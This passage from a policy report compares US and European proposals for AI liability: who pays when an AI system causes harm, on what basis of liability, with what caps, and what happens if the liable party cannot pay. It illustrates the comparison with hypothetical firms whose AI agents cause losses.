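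Federal legislators are also considering safety duties for the most advanced developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model's release, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

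The draft's effect on victims depends on details that had yet to appear. A duty of care helps them collect only if they can sue when a company breaches it. If the law left enforcement to the government and replaced state tort claims, victims could lose their current right to sue for negligence. The AI LEAD Act avoids this danger because it overrides only state laws that conflict with it and allows stronger ones.

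The draft Great American AI Act, released in June, would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Violations could lead to civil penalties and court orders. If a company were insolvent, penalties owed to the government could leave less money for its victims. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, DLA Piper (2026) reports.

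Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill along similar lines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion of damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developer and its models. These provisions aim to prevent a disaster and don't settle who would pay for one. Prevention is more useful than deciding who pays when the loss is too large for any company to cover, but victims of smaller failures also need someone to compensate them.

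### Which proposals make sure there is money?

The table compares the main proposals with a plan the European Parliament adopted in October 2020. "None reported" means published accounts of the bill describe no such provision.

| Proposal | Who pays | Basis of liability | Cap or protection | If that party can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or a deployer that modifies or intentionally misuses the system | Negligence, or strict liability for defects | None | The deployer may stand in for the developer |
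| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and users | Recklessness, or failure to set reasonable limits | None reported | None reported |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Strict liability | None reported | None reported |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Developer | Strict liability to outsiders | Defence if the system met a human standard of care | No substitute payer |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers | Strict liability for catastrophes | Five-year limit for open-weight releases | Other frontier developers that worked on the model |
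| RISE Act | The professional who used the system | Ordinary malpractice law | Developer protected unless it was reckless or worse | The professional's own insurance, if any |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Developer | Existing tort law | Defence for certified models | No substitute payer |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developer | Intent or recklessness for critical harms | Protected otherwise if it published safety reports | No substitute payer |
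| Senate draft of September 2026 | Not yet public | Duty of care | Not yet public | Not yet public |
| European Parliament's 2020 plan | Operator | Strict liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for other losses | Compulsory insurance for high-risk systems |

Of these, only the European plan clearly required someone to arrange the money before any harm happened. The AI LEAD Act and the institute's catastrophe bill add a second payer in some cases, but neither ensures that this payer has enough money. The RISE Act relies on insurance that professionals may already have. The other American proposals mainly determine whom a victim can sue.

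The European Parliament wanted strict liability for operators of AI systems officially listed as high-risk. As in the Expert Group's report, these operators could be deployers or developers, and both would have needed enough insurance to cover what they might owe. For other AI systems, courts would have presumed the operator was at fault unless it could show that it had taken proper care.

This plan would have helped the heating company's victims if its boiler agent had been on the list. It capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million in total for one operation of a system, which is roughly enough for all the passers-by. Without insurance, they could collect at most $200,000 from the company.

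The payments firm's victims would have gained very little. Even if the plan had covered their kind of financial loss, they would have had to share at most €1 million, which is little more than the firm already has. The cap would also have weakened the incentives of richer firms. A $10 million firm installs the $50,000 safeguards because they save it $100,000 a year in expected damages. With liability capped at €1 million, they would save it only about €10,000 a year, in damages or premiums. Unless victims could still sue for carelessness under national law, the rich firm would have had no more reason than the poor one to install the safeguards.

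Low caps make compulsory insurance easier to sell, because insurers know the most they could lose. But a cap could rise with the harm an agent can do, for example by following its transfer limit. The payments firm would then need up to $10 million of cover, or $5 million if it installed the limit. Both amounts are far below the few hundred million dollars that insurers have indicated they might offer against an AI catastrophe, though a small firm might still struggle to find a policy that doesn't exclude AI.

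The Parliament's rules for AI systems outside the high-risk list would also have made the operator pay when a third party interfered with a system and caused harm, if that person was untraceable or "impecunious" (had no money). If a hacker had taken over a business's AI agent, for example, the business could have owed the damages instead. The rule didn't require the business to have insurance, so the victims would still have depended on what it owned.

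The European Commission did not adopt the plan. Its 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance, and the Commission later withdrew it.
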